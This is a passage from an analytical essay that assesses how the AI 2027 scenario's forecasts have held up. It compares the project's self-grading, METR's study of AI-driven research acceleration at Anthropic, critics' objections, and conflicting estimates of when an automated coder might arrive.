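The project calculated that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring an automated coder in mid-2027, and progress at 60% would bring one in early 2028. Both dates are consistent with the scenario's automated coder arriving after about 20 months, around the end of 2026 and shortly before the superhuman coder of March 2027. On that assumption, the full range of 70% to 90% would put the automated coder's arrival between February and August 2027.

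The April calculation seems to have used a different starting point. The project said then that a 65% pace implied an automated coder in 2028. That is correct if the story takes 23 months to reach the superhuman coder, but 20 months would give October 2027. If the project did switch, the change alone makes the August date about four months earlier.

Kokotajlo used the 75% figure as a fourth forecasting method, alongside time horizons, uplift and revenue. This moved his median by one month. He found it interesting that all four methods roughly agreed.

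#### What self-grading can miss

The project chose which predictions to grade, how to combine them and how to change the method between gradings. In August it dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the SWE-bench miss would have counted against it. Dropping them was sensible because they were out of date, but some of the apparent improvement since April may come from the new selection.

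Other choices lowered the score. The biggest error was in a prediction about AI's prominence in public opinion, because a survey suggested that this prominence had not changed. Leaving that prediction out would have given a faster pace and an earlier date, and there is a case for doing so because public attention has little to do with how fast AI learns to code.

A more serious difficulty is that the average combines very different things. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and the construction of data centres, while the speedup from AI was far behind. The speedup matters more than the others because the story's later chapters depend on it. Until mid-2026, AI 2027 could stay roughly on schedule if ordinary trends continued. After that it requires AI to accelerate its own development, so a steady 75% pace is not a safe extrapolation in either direction.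 (The project explained that it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story *began*, which makes the speedup awkward to express as a pace.)

The project also graded the story's events. It thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate and the one on mid-2026 less so. In the mid-2026 chapter, China merges its AI projects into a national effort, which had not happened. The story's OpenBrain is also secure by then against major criminal hackers and malicious insiders. The project doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was yet secure against current AI agents. The story put Chinese models about six months behind the leaders, and the project measured a gap of about seven months.

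Outsiders have checked the predictions less often. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that almost all of the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. Taking six months to make five months of predicted progress is a pace of about 83%, which is within the project's range, although according to the post these were the easiest predictions to verify.

Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 offers a better comparison, because the people surveyed did not grade their own predictions. The large group's median prediction for RE-Bench was almost exactly right. This suggests that benchmark scores are fairly predictable a year ahead, so getting them about right is little reason to trust a scenario's date for a superhuman coder.

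### Three months that changed the forecast

In its August grading, the project thought AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario's schedule, but in the November update Lifland and colleagues concluded that it was five months ahead. Either AI began helping far more in the second half of 2026, or one of the estimates is badly wrong.

The new estimate comes from METR's study of Anthropic. To turn it into a date, the forecasters kept only the runs of their existing model in which AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The median is later if the runs must also show a speedup of 1.2 times in May, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than is typical in runs chosen on the November figure alone.

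This method bases the February date on runs that the forecasters had considered very unlikely, which is a weakness. Even with inputs from Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, fewer than 4% of runs reached 1.7. The forecasters looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. A model that was this far off may not predict the following months well, even after filtering.

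Simpler extrapolations give later dates. If AI's judgement about which experiments to run keeps improving at its recent rate, a superhuman researcher arrives between July and September 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out gives late 2027, and extrapolating from its staff's estimates of their own speedup gives mid-2028. These extrapolations don't allow for AI accelerating progress further, and they all rely heavily on evidence from one company.

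That evidence is hard for anyone else to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that most of the tasks had clear answers, and that the estimated acceleration falls from about 1.9 times to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

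The result would be much less surprising with the lower figure. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.4-times speedup, it makes progress 1.32 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires researchers to work about twice as fast as they would without AI, which is slightly less than Kokotajlo's August inputs implied for November.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes how much AI contributed. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli thinks the computing power used for experiments is a likely cause. A company that gives its researchers more chips will test more ideas whether or not AI writes the code. This objection is consistent with the AI Futures Project's own equations, which treat experiments as limited by chips as well as by labour.

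In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the update but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also wondered why the forecasters had needed METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

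### How far away is an automated coder?

AI companies are clearly closer to an automated coder than they were in April 2025, but the available measures differ on how far they still have to go. Kokotajlo expected an automated coder to make coding 20 times as fast. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic's researchers work about 3.7 times as fast. If coding has sped up by the same factor, the speed that AI adds must double a little under three more times. At Kokotajlo's rate of one doubling every five months, that would take just over a year.

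The wait looks much longer when measured by time horizons. If the usual ratio holds, GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours at 50% reliability corresponds to two or three hours at 80%. Kokotajlo required a horizon of one year of work, about ten doublings away, which would take more than three years at four months per doubling. Lifland's requirement of 125 years is 16 or 17 doublings away. The two measures can both be right only if horizons are about to grow much faster, or if an AI can replace programmers long before its time horizon on METR's tasks meets these requirements.

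By the full model's formula, coding goes 3.7 times as fast when AI supplies unlimited labour on about 82% of coding tasks and people do the rest. The definition of an automated coder requires that the company be able to work without those people, so AI must also be able to do the remaining 18% or so. Those tasks probably include the work that AI is worst at, such as vague projects, changes that are expensive to test and, judging by RSI Bench, pre-training.

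AI's work also still needs human review. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October study, covered by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human reviewers could not keep up. The summary doesn't describe the companies involved, and leading AI companies may have automated more of their review. But a company can't dismiss its engineers while it depends on them to approve changes.

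Anthropic's official statements concern a different threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its criterion for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, the company's AI must be improving at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met the criterion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had passed an early-warning threshold by mid-July.

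A company could double its rate of progress and still need all its programmers. To test directly for an automated coder, it would have to compare a team of AIs working without human coders with a team of human coders working without AI. METR's experience with its own experiments suggests that few engineers would volunteer to work without AI.
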